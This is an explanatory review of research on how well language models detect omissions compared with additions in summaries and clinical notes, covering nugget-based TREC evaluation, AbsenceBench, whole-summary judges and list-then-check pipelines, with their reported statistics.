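When people write the key facts, GPT-4 matches them to a summary about as well as a person does. On individual facts, it agreed with the human labels at a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.65, while the three human annotators agreed with each other at 0.66. When the model writes the key facts, the correlation with human scores on single summaries falls from 0.69 to 0.57. Even then, the selection of what matters in the article is a person's, because the model derives the key facts from the reference summary when no human list exists, according to the paper. The drop therefore reflects only the effect of letting a model divide that selection into facts. It somewhat exaggerates this effect because the human scores are based on the human list, as in Nawrath and colleagues' study.

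G-Eval's low figure for single summaries is not entirely a fair measure of whole-summary ratings, because the comparison used its standard ratings of coherence and relevance, which don't directly measure missing facts. Song and colleagues also tried versions of G-Eval adapted to completeness, including one that used key facts, but FineSurE still did better. The choice of model also matters. With people's key facts, the correlation on single summaries ranged from 0.09 for a small open model to 0.76 for Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, counting only cases where the model followed the output format.

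More recently, Sood, Gardiner and Condell (2026), in *Token Distribution versus Data Volume*, had an open model label facts in meeting summaries for completeness, faithfulness and conciseness, and two people relabelled 741 of them. On completeness, the model agreed with each person at a kappa of 0.71 to 0.76, while the two people agreed with each other at 0.79 to 0.84 across the three kinds of label. In 87–94% of the cases where both people disagreed with the model, it had been too lenient, accepting a fact that they rejected. Sood and colleagues therefore treat their scores as upper bounds. Leniency is the more harmful error for someone looking for omissions, because they won't know to check a fact that the model wrongly marks as covered.

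### Why rankings agree when single scores do not

G-Eval's correlations of 0.91 for systems and 0.31 for summaries come from the same ratings. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021), in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*, define the two kinds of agreement as follows:

- *System level*: average each system's scores over all the documents, then correlate the machine's averages with people's averages.
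- *Summary level*: for each document, correlate the machine's and people's scores for the different systems' summaries, then average these correlations over the documents.

Averaging first removes much of the random error. Suppose the true coverage of a group of systems has a standard deviation of 0.05, and the machine's score for one summary has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.15. On a single document, the correlation between the machine's scores and true coverage is

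0.05 / √(0.05² + 0.15²) ≈ 0.32.

Averaging over 100 documents shrinks the random error tenfold, to 0.015, and raises the correlation to

0.05 / √(0.05² + 0.015²) ≈ 0.96.

The score for each summary is no more accurate than before. Anyone choosing between two summarizers can rely on the averages, but a nurse reading one patient's summary has only that summary's score, with whatever error it contains.

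Systematic errors, by contrast, can leave the correlation unchanged at both levels. If a machine adds 0.1 to every score, the correlation stays the same, but every summary seems more complete than it is. The same happens if the machine overlooks a kind of omission that all the systems make equally often.

System-level agreement also looks high because the systems in these tests differ widely. In *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) used Kendall's tau to measure how well metrics agreed with human judgements. Tau is 1 if two rankings are the same, 0 if they agree on as many pairs as they disagree on, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For ROUGE-1, tau was 0.45 on one collection and 0.73 on another. The researchers then kept only pairs of systems whose ROUGE-1 scores differed by less than half a point on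 a 100-point scale, which is about the average improvement that recent papers had reported. Tau fell to 0.08 and 0.0, so ROUGE was hardly better than chance for these pairs. There were few pairs this close, and people's judgements may not separate them reliably, so the exact values are uncertain.

The confidence intervals are wide even without this restriction. In the 2021 paper, the three researchers calculated them by *bootstrapping*, which means drawing systems and documents at random from the data, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the correlation each time. For ROUGE-2, which counts pairs of adjacent words, the 95% interval for the system-level tau was 0.49 to 0.74 on a collection with 58 systems and −0.09 to 0.84 on one with only 16. They estimate from the second interval that ROUGE-2 puts between 9% and 54% of system pairs in the wrong order.

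System-level correlations are higher than summary-level ones but less precisely known. Adding documents doesn't fully fix the imprecision, because 16 systems is still a small sample. When Deutsch and colleagues resampled only the documents, their 95% confidence intervals for another metric's system-level correlation contained the value from fresh data just 58–70% of the time. Resampling the systems as well raised that to 82–98%.

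### Nuggets at TREC

The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which NIST runs to compare search systems, has the most direct evidence on what happens when a model decides which facts matter. Its track on *retrieval-augmented generation* tests systems that search a large collection of documents and use what they find to write an answer of up to 400 words. TREC calls its content units *nuggets*. Assessors label a nugget *vital* if a good answer must include it and *okay* if it is useful but not essential. Because there is no reference answer to divide into nuggets, whoever writes them has to read the relevant documents and choose which facts to include. This is much closer to making a content plan than anything GPT-4 did in FineSurE.

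*The Great Nugget Recall* (Pradeep, Campos and colleagues, 2025) reports that writing the nuggets by hand took NIST's assessors about 2.5 hours per question, while editing a list drafted by GPT-4o took about an hour. In the fully automatic version, a model first judges which documents are relevant. GPT-4o then goes through them while revising a list of at most 30 nuggets, labels each nugget vital or okay, and keeps the top 20. GPT-4o also judges how well each answer supports each nugget. An answer's main score is the share of vital nuggets that it fully supports.

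The researchers compared these versions on 45 sets of answers to 56 questions. For 36 questions, assessors had edited the nuggets and done the matching themselves. The fully automatic scores ranked the systems in nearly the same order as these assessors did (tau 0.89). Within single questions, the average tau was only 0.49, so about a quarter of the pairs of answers were in the wrong order, leaving ties aside. When GPT-4o did only the matching and used the assessors' edited nuggets, the average rose to 0.66, or about one pair in six in the wrong order. Pradeep and colleagues conclude that the fully automatic version is not good enough for diagnosing individual answers.

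For the other 20 questions, assessors wrote the nuggets without a draft, and system-level agreement with the automatic scores was lower, at 0.73. Having fewer questions explains some of the drop, since a sample of 20 questions with edited nuggets gave 0.83. Pradeep and colleagues suggest that the rest may come from anchoring, because people who edit a model's list tend to accept its selection of what matters. If so, the 0.89 overstates how closely the model's selection matches what people would choose on their own.

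Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026) found similar results the next year, in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*. The questions were longer and had several parts, and assessors judged the answers to 22 of them by hand. For the vital-nugget score, agreement with people was weakest when models did everything, better when people decided which documents were relevant, and strongest when people also edited the nuggets and a model only did the matching. However, for a second measure, the share of a question's parts that an answer covers, automating the matching lowered agreement on the ranking of systems below the level reached with model-written nuggets.

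Machine and human scores differed even where the rankings agreed. Upadhyay and colleagues list 20 sets of answers that both people and GPT-4.1 matched against the same edited nuggets. The model scored every set higher than the assessors did, raising the average from 0.25 to 0.34, but only 14 of the 190 possible pairs changed order. In the 2024 data, GPT-4o erred in the other direction, marking 27% of the edited nuggets as fully supported where assessors marked 36%. A machine's coverage score is therefore hard to interpret on its own. GPT-4.1's average suggests that about two thirds of the vital nuggets are missing, while the assessors' average suggests three quarters.

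Several other projects divide the work the same way. *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026) argues that models make it practical to automate the matching while people keep control of what to match. *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (2026) describes another track that uses human-curated nuggets throughout, with people matching them to short reports and a model matching them to long ones. *DoGMaTiQ* (2026) presents a way to generate nuggets automatically and notes that an earlier automatic scorer ranked systems well only with human-written nuggets.

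Machine scoring also risks being circular. According to *Insider Knowledge* (2026), a capable system can reproduce nuggets that came from a language model. This may inflate the system's score, and it makes omissions harder to see. Suppose a model lists the seal, the vibration and the delivery date as the vital facts in the pump report, but leaves out the speed limit. A similar model that writes the summary is likely to include the same three facts. The summary then gets full marks even though it omits the speed limit.

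### Errors in the reference

If machines do best with people's choices, the reliability of the score depends on how good those choices are. Fox and colleagues used a model to audit the 98 reference notes, which come from collections that researchers use to score AI-written notes, and instructed it not to count valid paraphrases. The model found that all 98 differed materially from their transcripts, meaning in ways that could change how someone understands or manages the patient's condition.

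| | PriMock57 | ACI-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Notes | 53 | 45 |
| Material discrepancies per note | 10.7 | 7.1 |
| Discrepancies of all grades | 1,030 | 703 |
| Missing facts | 574 (56%) | 356 (51%) |
| Statements that contain an error | 195 | 98 |
| Unsupported statements | 154 | 193 |
| Uncertainty turned into certainty | 107 | 56 |

The last row covers cases like a doctor telling a patient "i think you've got a little contusion" and the note recording a definite diagnosis.

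These errors make a coverage score too high when a new note shares the reference's omissions, and too low when it leaves out an unsupported statement that the reference contains. A more accurate matching model would only reproduce the reference's errors more closely.

The counts are probably too high. The audit used a single model, which applied a strict standard of completeness. PriMock57's notes are meant to be terse case summaries, which especially inflates the number of missing facts. The researchers also work for a company that sells evaluation tools.

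In a test on another set of consultations, the method that extracts facts from transcripts recovered 646 of the 650 facts that people had listed. But it listed an average of 42 required facts per consultation, where people had listed 24. The test shows that the method rarely misses facts people consider necessary, but not whether the additional facts it lists should be required.

The references would be inadequate even if these caveats explained most of the missing facts. In PriMock57, 310 of the missing facts were material, or almost six per note. Even if four fifths of them reflect the auditor's strictness or the terse format, the average note would still lack one fact that could affect a patient's care. A reference that lacks such a fact can't show that a summary omits it too, and these are the omissions that matter most. Fox and colleagues therefore built their own answer key from the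 transcripts, and methods that use no reference also start from the transcripts.

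## Do language models miss omissions more often than additions?

To compare the two faults fairly, researchers need to know what is wrong with each text, so they take a sound text, delete or add something, and record whether a model finds the change. In most of these tests, models miss omissions more often than additions. The size of the difference depends on the model, whether it can reason before answering, and how the researchers treat false alarms.

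### Finding deleted lines

The simplest version of the task requires no judgment about which content is important, because every missing line counts. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave 14 models a text and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, and asked them to list the missing lines. The texts were poems, number sequences and changes to computer code, and the two versions together averaged about 5,000 tokens.

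The score is the F1 used with ROUGE, calculated by comparing the lines a model names with the lines that are missing. A model that copied out the whole original would name every missing line but score only about 18%.

Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest average score, 71% with reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 70% with reasoning and 67% without it, and GPT-4.1 averaged 49%. No model scored above 40% on the code changes.

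For comparison, Fu and colleagues inserted lines about Harry Potter into the poems and code at the same rate and asked three of the models to list the extra lines.

| Model | Poems: deleted | Poems: inserted | Code: deleted | Code: inserted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 74% | 99.5% | 36% | 97% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 30% | 99.5% | 31% | 92% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 33% | 99.5% | 29% | 86% |

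The average difference is 57 percentage points, but the test made insertions easier to detect. The prompt told the models that the extra lines were related to Harry Potter, and such lines stand out in a poem or a program even to a reader who hasn't seen the original. A fairer test would have inserted lines in the style of the text.

Models also did worse on poems and number sequences when fewer lines were missing. Fu and colleagues suspect that long gaps are easier because a model can keep reciting the original until it reaches a line that is still in the copy. If so, a text missing only one line is the hardest case.

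### Is attention the cause?

Fu and colleagues suggest that the difficulty comes from attention, the mechanism by which most language models relate one part of their input to another. Roughly, each position in the text has a key, and the model draws information from the positions whose keys best match what it needs. Attention can match an inserted line because the line has its own keys, but a deleted line has no keys in the edited copy to match.

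To test this, they put a marker reading "missing line" wherever they had deleted a line. Average scores rose from 67% to 83% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (without reasoning), from 36% to 52% for GPT-4.1-mini and from 40% to 62% for Llama 4 Maverick. A row of underscores also raised scores, but by less.

These gains fit the attention explanation but don't rule out others. The marker also shows how many lines are missing and where, so the model only has to look up the same place in the original. That would make the task easier for a person too. A checker can't use this remedy on a summary because, as Fox and colleagues point out, anyone who knew where to put the marker would already have found the omission.

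All 14 models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. A short program can solve the task exactly by comparing the lines, so a model that can write and run code hardly needs to read them. No such program exists for summaries, which leave out most of the source on purpose and reword the rest.

### Judging words and listing words

To report an omission, a model has to come up with the missing item. Chen and colleagues measured how much harder it is to list the members of a set than to judge one candidate at a time. In each of 240 tasks, they gave the model 15 English words and a simple rule, such as "contains a double letter" or "ends in s". The model listed every word that fit the rule in one version of the task, and answered yes or no about a single word in the other. The rule determines the right answer in every case.

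The table gives F1 scores. The sizes of the Qwen2.5 models, an open family from Alibaba, are in billions of parameters (B).

| Model | Listing | Judging |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 0.26 | 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 0.41 | 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5, 14B | 0.48 | 0.76 |
| Qwen2.5, 72B | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5.1 with reasoning | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 with reasoning | 0.96 | 1.00 |

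The models could interpret the rules but had difficulty applying them to a whole list in one pass. When Chen and colleagues asked the three smaller Qwen models to write each rule as a line of code and then ran that code on the words, the results were almost perfect (0.98 to 1.00).

Proposals for AI oversight rely on a generator–verifier gap, meaning that checking an output is easier than producing it. When reviewing a summary, this gap helps only with additions, because they are already in the text.

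Even a low reasoning setting closed the gap for GPT-5.1 and nearly closed it for Claude Opus 4.8. Chen and colleagues explain that a model allowed to reason can go through the words one by one and apply the rule to each, which turns listing into a series of judgements.

There is no rule like this for deciding whether a fact is important enough to include, because that depends on the reader, the length limit and the other facts. A model can reason through the pump report line by line, but it has no test to apply to each one unless a written purpose or rubric provides it.

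Chen and colleagues also tested reasoning on a task without a ready-made rule. The models had to write automatic tests for a program from a description of what it should do, so they had to work out for themselves what counts as correct. Without reasoning, the models' tests rejected more than half of the correct programs. Reasoning cut the gap between judging programs and writing tests from 0.27 to 0.10 for Claude Opus 4.8 but did not reduce it for GPT-5.1. Choosing salient facts is probably more like this task than like looking for double letters, though none of these studies tested that directly.

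### Reviewing a draft

Chen and colleagues next gave models an answer key to correct. Each key had three to eight entries, the words that the dictionary database WordNet lists for a given meaning. The researchers left some keys intact, added two wrong words to others, and removed two right words from the rest. The models could remove words, add words or do both.

| Reviewer | Planted extra words caught | Planted omissions found | Words removed per sound key | Words added per sound key |
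|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 71% | 10% | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5, 14B | 86% | 15% | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 72B | 86% | 38% | 1.1 | 5.5 |

In the first two columns, the smaller models appear six or seven times better at catching extra words than missing ones, but the other columns make that ratio hard to trust. The 7B model removed two correct words from the average sound key, so it must have caught some of the planted words by luck. The 72B model found more omissions, but it also added about five times as many unnecessary words. Some of those may have been valid synonyms that WordNet lacks.

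To remove the doubt about synonyms, Chen and colleagues repeated the review with the 15-word lists and simple rules. They gave GPT-5.1 every candidate and the rule, so it only had to compare them with the key. They then subtracted the share of sound keys to which the model made the same kind of edit.

| Task | Planted fault | Found | Same kind of edit on sound keys | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
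| Word lists with a rule | extra words | 94% | 64% | +0.30 |
| Word lists with a rule | omissions | 64% | 54% | +0.09 |
| WordNet synonyms | extra words | 86% | 65% | +0.20 |
| WordNet synonyms | omissions | 57% | 84% | −0.27 |

For the word lists, GPT-5.1's 95% interval for omissions runs from −0.01 to 0.20, so the data can't distinguish its performance from no ability at all. For extra words, the interval runs from 0.22 to 0.40. The subtraction is a harsh correction and can make a score negative, because a reviewer gets credit only for naming the planted word, while any unnecessary edit counts against it. However, the correction treats both faults alike, and GPT-5.1 still scores higher on extra words.

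GPT-5.1 was poor at reviewing for either kind of error, and it introduced errors into most of the keys that were already correct. Chen and colleagues tested reasoning on listing and on writing tests, but not on reviewing a draft. A reasoning model that can list the right words almost perfectly should be able to compare its list with the key, so the word-list result may not hold for reasoning models.

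The paper also describes a company's system in which models wrote school test questions and answer keys, then reviewed the keys. An automatic grader attributed 316 faulty keys to omissions and 33 to wrong entries. From one round of review to the next, wrong entries became rarer while omissions became more common. But when the grader rechecked failed questions of this type, it reached the same verdict only 25% of the time, so Chen and colleagues treat the ratio as evidence that omissions were more common, not as a measure of how much more common.

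Training a model with an incomplete answer key can hurt its performance. Chen and colleagues trained a 3B model to name synonyms, rewarding answers that appeared in a key written by the 14B model. That key contained only half of the accepted words. The trained model gave an accepted answer 73% of the time, compared with 91% when the reward came from the full WordNet list. This gap can't be attributed to omissions alone, because the key also contained wrong answers and the final test used the same WordNet list that produced the 91% result. On a number task, where the model-written key contained 93% of the right answers, the gap was only about two percentage points.

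Chen and colleagues cite a contrary result from software testing. Konstantinou and colleagues found that models were better at writing a check for a program than at telling whether an existing check was correct. Chen's group considers this compatible with its own findings, since writing one correct check is much easier than writing down everything a program should accept.

### One error per clinical note

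Unlike an answer key, which is a list, a summary is prose that rewords its source. Fox and colleagues tested how well language models judge clinical notes against transcripts of the consultations. They corrected the reference notes using lists of facts from the transcripts, then made copies with one error each. Their main test uses 293 notes with an omission, 202 with an addition or an altered fact, and 112 correct notes.

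Removing a fact completely from a clinical note was surprisingly hard. Of 126 attempts, only 71 passed a check by models from two families. Most of the others failed because the fact was still somewhere in the note or because the text no longer read naturally. Clinical notes are repetitive, and nearly a third of the facts in the sound notes appeared more than once. The researchers therefore also included omissions that left a fragment of the fact behind, and omissions that removed the main statement but left a repetition of it elsewhere in the note.

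The eight whole-summary judges all used the same GPT-family model but differed in three ways. Each judge checked either only whether the transcript supports the note, or also whether anything important is missing. It gave either a yes-or-no answer or a score from 0 to 10. It read the note either once or eight times, with the results averaged. The columns for additions and omissions show paired discrimination, where 0.5 is chance.

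| What the judge checks | Answer | Readings | Additions | Omissions | Notes with an omission flagged | Sound notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support | yes/no | 1 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Support | yes/no | 8 | 0.90 | 0.51 | 9.6% | 7.4% |
| Support | 0–10 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.55 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Support | 0–10 | 8 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| Support and completeness | yes/no | 1 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
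| Support and completeness | yes/no | 8 | 0.87 | 0.59 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Support and completeness | 0–10 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| Support and completeness | 0–10 | 8 | 0.94 | 0.63 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

The first four judges were not told to look for missing content, so their low scores on omissions are only weak evidence that models miss omissions more often. For the four judges that were told to look for it, paired discrimination was still 0.79 to 0.94 for additions and only 0.54 to 0.63 for omissions.

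Disagreement about which facts matter explains only a small part of the gap. The judges may have been right to ignore some of these omissions, since some of the missing facts are minor and a fact that the note repeats elsewhere isn't entirely lost. But the best judge scored only 0.68 on omissions that Fox and colleagues' rubric grades as critical, and 0.69 on those that leave no trace of the fact. On omissions where the note repeats the fact elsewhere, it scored 0.53, close to chance.

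The planted additions may have been unusually easy to spot. Fox and colleagues checked this with MEDEC, a collection of medical texts in which physicians labelled the errors. The best judge scored 0.83 there, lower than the 0.94 on the planted additions but still well above its 0.63 on omissions. The tasks differ, because MEDEC supplies no source and the judge has to recognise that a statement is medically wrong.

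### Why the remedies mostly changed the flag rate

Suppose a judge gives every note a suspicion score and flags those above a threshold. If notes with omissions score clearly higher than sound notes, a well-placed threshold separates them. If the two groups score nearly the same, moving the threshold raises or lowers the number flagged in both.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Assume that the scores in each group follow a normal distribution with the same spread, and let *d* be the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. Then

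AUROC = Φ(*d* / √2),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The best AUROC among the eight judges was 0.575 for omissions, which corresponds to a *d* of about 0.27. The same judge's AUROC on the MEDEC errors was 0.811, or a *d* of about 1.25.

| False-alarm rate | Share of faults found at AUROC 0.575 | At AUROC 0.811 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8% | 35% |
| 10% | 16% | 49% |
| 32% | 42% | 78% |

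The two yes/no judges that looked for missing content found 40–42% of the omissions with false-alarm rates of about 32%, close to the middle column. Most of the difference between them and the judge that found 8.3% comes from how readily they flag a note rather than how well they detect omissions.

In all four pairs of judges, asking about completeness led the judge to flag more of the notes with an omission, but also more of the sound notes. On MEDEC, which contains no omissions, adding a request to check for completeness increased the share of faulty texts that a judge flagged from 88% to 97%, and its false-alarm rate from 53% to 73%. Its AUROC stayed at about 0.8. The request made the judge stricter about everything, including texts in which nothing was missing.

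One wording change did bring a small but real improvement. The judge that Fox and colleagues' company uses in production has a prompt stating that omissions are not errors. Deleting that statement didn't help, but when they also added an instruction to report clinically significant omissions, the judge flagged 26% of the notes with an omission instead of 13%, while the false-alarm rate stayed at 12%. Paired discrimination was still only 0.56.

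Voting can correct random slips, but not an omission that the model overlooks on every reading. In 63% of the pairs, the judge that scored support and completeness once gave the sound note and the copy with the omission the same score. Averaging eight scores reduced ties to 41% of pairs. But some of the broken ties favored the copy with the omission, so paired discrimination rose only from 0.59 to 0.63.

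The researchers optimized the prompts with GEPA, which tries a prompt on examples, has a model study the mistakes and rewrite the prompt, and keeps versions that score better. The rewritten prompt for the best whole-summary judge passed their acceptance test, but it improved paired discrimination by just 0.004 on consultations the optimizer had not seen. It found 11 of 131 omissions there, compared with 17 for the original prompt, at the same false-alarm rate.

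An earlier search had produced a prompt that told the judge to list the facts in the transcript before checking the note. This didn't help at first either, because the judge had to answer without reasoning and within 1,024 tokens, which left little room to follow the instruction. That limit partly explains the optimizer's failure.

### How far do the results depend on the setup?

All eight judges worked under the same limit, which Fox and colleagues chose to match the cost and speed that companies usually accept. To test the limit's effect, they gave one judge a large reasoning budget and tested it on 131 of the omissions. Paired discrimination rose from 0.57 to 0.67. A prompt that the researchers wrote specifically for omissions, with eight worked examples, barely improved paired discrimination (0.64 to 0.65). The larger reasoning budget also improved results for additions, so it didn't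 narrow the gap, although this subset contained only 20 additions.

Gemini 3.1 Pro did considerably better on single notes when the researchers ran two of the judges on it with the same prompts. The judge that scored support and completeness once reached 0.68 on omissions and 0.96 on additions, so the gap remained. But it flagged 20% of the notes with an omission and only 2% of the sound ones, compared with 5% and 6% for the GPT-family model. Flagging every note that scored below a perfect 10 would have caught 45% of the notes with an omission, with a false-alarm rate just under 10%.

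That is a usable detector by the researchers' standard, which allows up to 10% false alarms. They caution that this threshold works only because Gemini gave most of the sound notes a perfect score, which may not happen elsewhere. Gemini also can't run with reasoning switched off, so a small amount of reasoning may explain some of its advantage. Even so, the result shows that whole-summary judges can sometimes detect omissions, although the evidence suggests they detect them much less well than additions.

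Judges also did better on real notes. Fox and colleagues ran the best GPT-family judge on 261 notes written by three commercial products, including 87 with an omission that a panel of models had verified. The judge flagged 30% of those 87 and 10% of the notes in which the panel had found nothing wrong, compared with 8% and 6.5% in the test with planted omissions. Real notes often lack several facts, so a judge has more chances to notice one, but it may not be the one the panel verified.

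The researchers' commercial interest is also a reason for some caution, because they recommend a checking method they designed and benefit if ordinary judges do poorly. But their company's own production judge also did badly, scoring 0.52 on omissions and 0.89 on additions, and they have published the prompts and the verdicts on the planted errors so that others can examine them. They also acknowledge one published result on the reliability of judges that suggests the opposite.

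*Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides some independent support from chatbot answers to patients' medical questions. It compared three models' verdicts on whether an answer was complete with those of clinicians, using three rubrics of increasing detail. AUROC was between 0.49 and 0.66. Even with the models' verdicts, clinicians would have had to read more than 90% of all the answers to catch 90% of the incomplete ones. More detailed rubrics and worked examples again changed how readily the models flagged an answer, but not how well they separated complete answers from incomplete ones. The study did not compare omissions with additions, so it supports the finding that models are weak on omissions, but not that they are weaker on omissions than on additions.

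It also compared the reasons behind the verdicts. When a model and a clinician both called an answer incomplete, they named the same main omission only 25% of the time, and in 30% of cases their reasons were entirely different. Some of the mismatch may not be model error, since clinicians also disagree with each other about which information matters most. But even when a model correctly labels an answer incomplete, someone who relies on its explanation can still add the wrong fact.

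## Does listing the source's facts first make the check easier?

A judge that reads a whole summary and looks for gaps has nothing specific to search for. A *list-then-check method* replaces that open question with many closed ones, in four steps:

1. A model lists the facts in the source without seeing the summary, so the summary's own selection can't influence the list.
2. A model drops unsupported or repeated facts and grades the rest by importance.
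3. A model looks for each fact in the summary and gives a separate verdict on it.
4. A rule turns these verdicts into a decision to flag the summary or let it pass.

For the pump report, the first step lists the twelve facts. Suppose the second step grades the vibration and the speed limit as critical, and the third finds nine facts missing from the summary. A rule that flags any summary that omits a critical fact would flag this one because the speed limit is missing. The other eight omissions would not affect the result.

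### Weighing facts by what they could change

In *MED-OMIT*, Schumacher, Rosenthal and colleagues (2023) developed the method for summaries of what patients tell their doctors. They used GPT-4 to list the facts in a conversation and mark those that the summary fully or partly left out. To decide which omissions mattered, the model also listed up to ten possible diagnoses and assessed how much each fact bore on them.

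Each omitted fact gets a penalty of 1 if it is critical, 0.5 if it is important and 0.1 otherwise. A second penalty protects facts that look minor but are the only evidence for or against some diagnosis. The model groups facts that point to the same underlying mechanism, and a fact in a group of *n* gets 1/*n*. The summary's score adds up the larger penalty for each omitted fact:

score = Σ max(*i*, *u*),

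where *i* is the fact's importance penalty and *u* is its highest group penalty.

In one example, a 49-year-old woman complains of tiredness and dizziness. The summary leaves out her low haemoglobin (scored 1), her slightly reduced heart function (0.5), and three facts scored 0.1 each, including a trip to Vermont, for a total of 1.8. Schumacher and colleagues note that the trip could become critical if the doctor suspected Lyme disease, so even here a fact's weight depends on the rest of the source.

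Three doctors reviewed 330 of the facts. They agreed with GPT-4 80% of the time on whether the summary omitted a fact, and 89.3% of the time on the fact's importance. They could see some of the model's answers before giving their own, which may have raised these figures. The study compared the method only with measures of word overlap and similarity, so it doesn't show whether listing the facts first finds more omissions than asking a single open question.

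### Lists against whole-summary judges

Fox and colleagues made that comparison on their clinical notes, each of which had one planted error. Their pipeline extracted an average of 39 facts from each consultation. A second model audited the list, removing one or two facts and grading the rest as critical, supporting or peripheral. The checking model then received the note and the list without the grades, because labeling a fact as critical might have changed how thoroughly the model checked for it.

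On 131 omissions that the researchers had set aside, a simpler version without the audit averaged a paired discrimination of 0.786 over three runs. The best whole-summary judge scored between 0.531 and 0.649 in its three runs on the same notes. The version with the audit scored 0.762, slightly below the simpler version, but only the audited version produces the grades needed to decide which missing facts justify a flag.

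That decision matters because a checker with a long list nearly always finds something missing. Without the audit, the checker reported 471 missing facts across 198 notes, though the researchers had removed at most 131. Some of the others may be real gaps, since the pipeline's list differed from the one used to prepare the notes. Many are presumably facts a good note can leave out.

Averaging the verdicts on the listed facts hides the important ones. Sound notes covered 95.3% of the facts on average and notes with an omission covered 92.9%, with partial credit and extra weight for important facts. Fox and colleagues instead flagged a note if any critical fact was missing. On held-out notes, this rule caught 20.6% of those with an omission, while a threshold on the average caught 7.6% at the same false-alarm rate of 2.1%.

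The second method used the optimizer's long prompt, which told the judge to list the transcript's facts first. Once the judge had room to reason, it gave most sound notes a perfect 10, so the researchers could flag every note that scored below 10.

The table shows how the methods did on all 293 notes with an omission and 112 sound notes.

| Method | Notes with an omission flagged | Notes with a critical omission flagged | Sound notes flagged | Cost |
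|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best whole-summary judge | 8.3% | – | 6.5% | $0.036 per note |
| Pipeline with graded facts | 24.6% | 39.7% | 2.7% | $0.45 per note |
| Single long prompt | 36.9% | 58.9% | 6.2% | $0.046 per run |

The figures for the long prompt come from a majority vote over three runs, so reproducing them costs about $0.14 per note. Single runs caught slightly more omissions (38.6–41.0%) but flagged 6.2–9.8% of the sound notes. The difference in false alarms between the two listing methods is uncertain because one wrongly flagged three notes and the other seven. The researchers chose both flagging rules after seeing some of the results. The pipeline caught 27.8% of the omissions that weren't used to choose its rule, so the choice doesn't seem to have inflated its detection rate.

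Listing is a large improvement, but both methods still miss most of the omissions. The results depend heavily on which facts the grader counts as critical. When the researchers also flagged notes for missing supporting facts, they caught 59.0% of the notes with an omission but also flagged 35.7% of the sound ones. One of the researchers, a physician, regraded ten of the facts that had triggered flags. He called only one critical when grading blind and six after reviewing the context, though he considered all ten clinically relevant.

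### The list and the separate verdicts

The pipeline differs from a whole-summary judge in several ways, and Fox and colleagues tested some of them separately. Splitting the open question into several general criteria hardly helped, giving a paired discrimination of 0.568. A judge that wrote its own checklist of about 25 items for each consultation reached 0.647. A simple method that listed about 62 facts and scored how many the note covered reached 0.817, but its built-in rule flagged almost every sound note.

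They also gave a whole-summary judge the pipeline's audited list of facts but still asked it for one overall score. On held-out notes, this raised paired discrimination from 0.570 to 0.634. The pipeline reached 0.786, so the list accounts for roughly a third of the gain, and they attribute the rest to judging each fact separately. This split is approximate because the result with the list comes from a single run. Letting the judge reason as well raised discrimination to 0.699, still below the pipeline's score.

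This result complicates the claim that most of the difficulty is in deciding what matters. The judge had a list of what mattered, but most of the gain came only when it had to give an answer for each item. Even with the list, it gave only four different scores across the 198 notes. For a language model, some of the difficulty is in going through the list carefully, which is in principle the easier half of the check.

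Separate verdicts don't always require a pipeline of separate calls. Dejl, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation*, compared three ways of finding what an answer leaves out of a set of background texts. One breaks the texts and the answer into small statements, then tests which statements imply which others. With *r* statements from the answer and *c* from the background, this takes

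2*rc* + *c*(*c* − 1)

comparisons. The pump summary has four statements and the report has twelve, so the method would need 228. Another method poses questions about the texts and compares the answers. The last gives a model everything at once and asks it to list the facts that the answer covers and the facts that it lacks.

This single call was surprisingly effective compared with the two pipelines, but less robust and harder to interpret. The tests used questions on which the background texts contradict each other, and answers that reflect only some of those texts. A missing side of a contradiction is probably easier to notice than one missing line in a hospital record. The single call also has to name individual facts, so it is more like the long prompt of Fox and colleagues than a judge that gives one score.

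### Is the test circular?

Fox and colleagues made their test notes by listing facts from each transcript and removing one. Their pipeline also lists facts from the transcript, using the same model to extract them. The pipeline may have done well because it resembles the way the researchers built the test.

They answer that the simple recipe with 62 facts had its own prompts and used a different model to extract the facts, yet reached 0.801 on the same notes as the pipeline. They also note that the extraction recovered nearly all the facts that people had written down for other consultations. The physician examined ten notes on which the pipeline and the best whole-summary judge disagreed, and he sided with the pipeline every time without knowing which method had given which verdict.

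The simple recipe shows that the result doesn't depend on particular prompts or on sharing a model with the test. But it also works by listing facts, and any test that defines an omission as a missing transcript fact will favor methods that list such facts. The physician's verdicts are more direct evidence that the facts were missing, but he is an author of the study and saw only ten notes.

Notes from commercial products provide a better test, because nobody planted their omissions. The pipeline flagged 45 of the 87 notes in which a panel of models had verified an omission. In 34 of those 45, it named the same fact as the panel, as measured by overlap in wording. It also flagged 22.4% of the notes that the panel had cleared, compared with 2.7% on the planted set, though the panel may have missed omissions in some of them.

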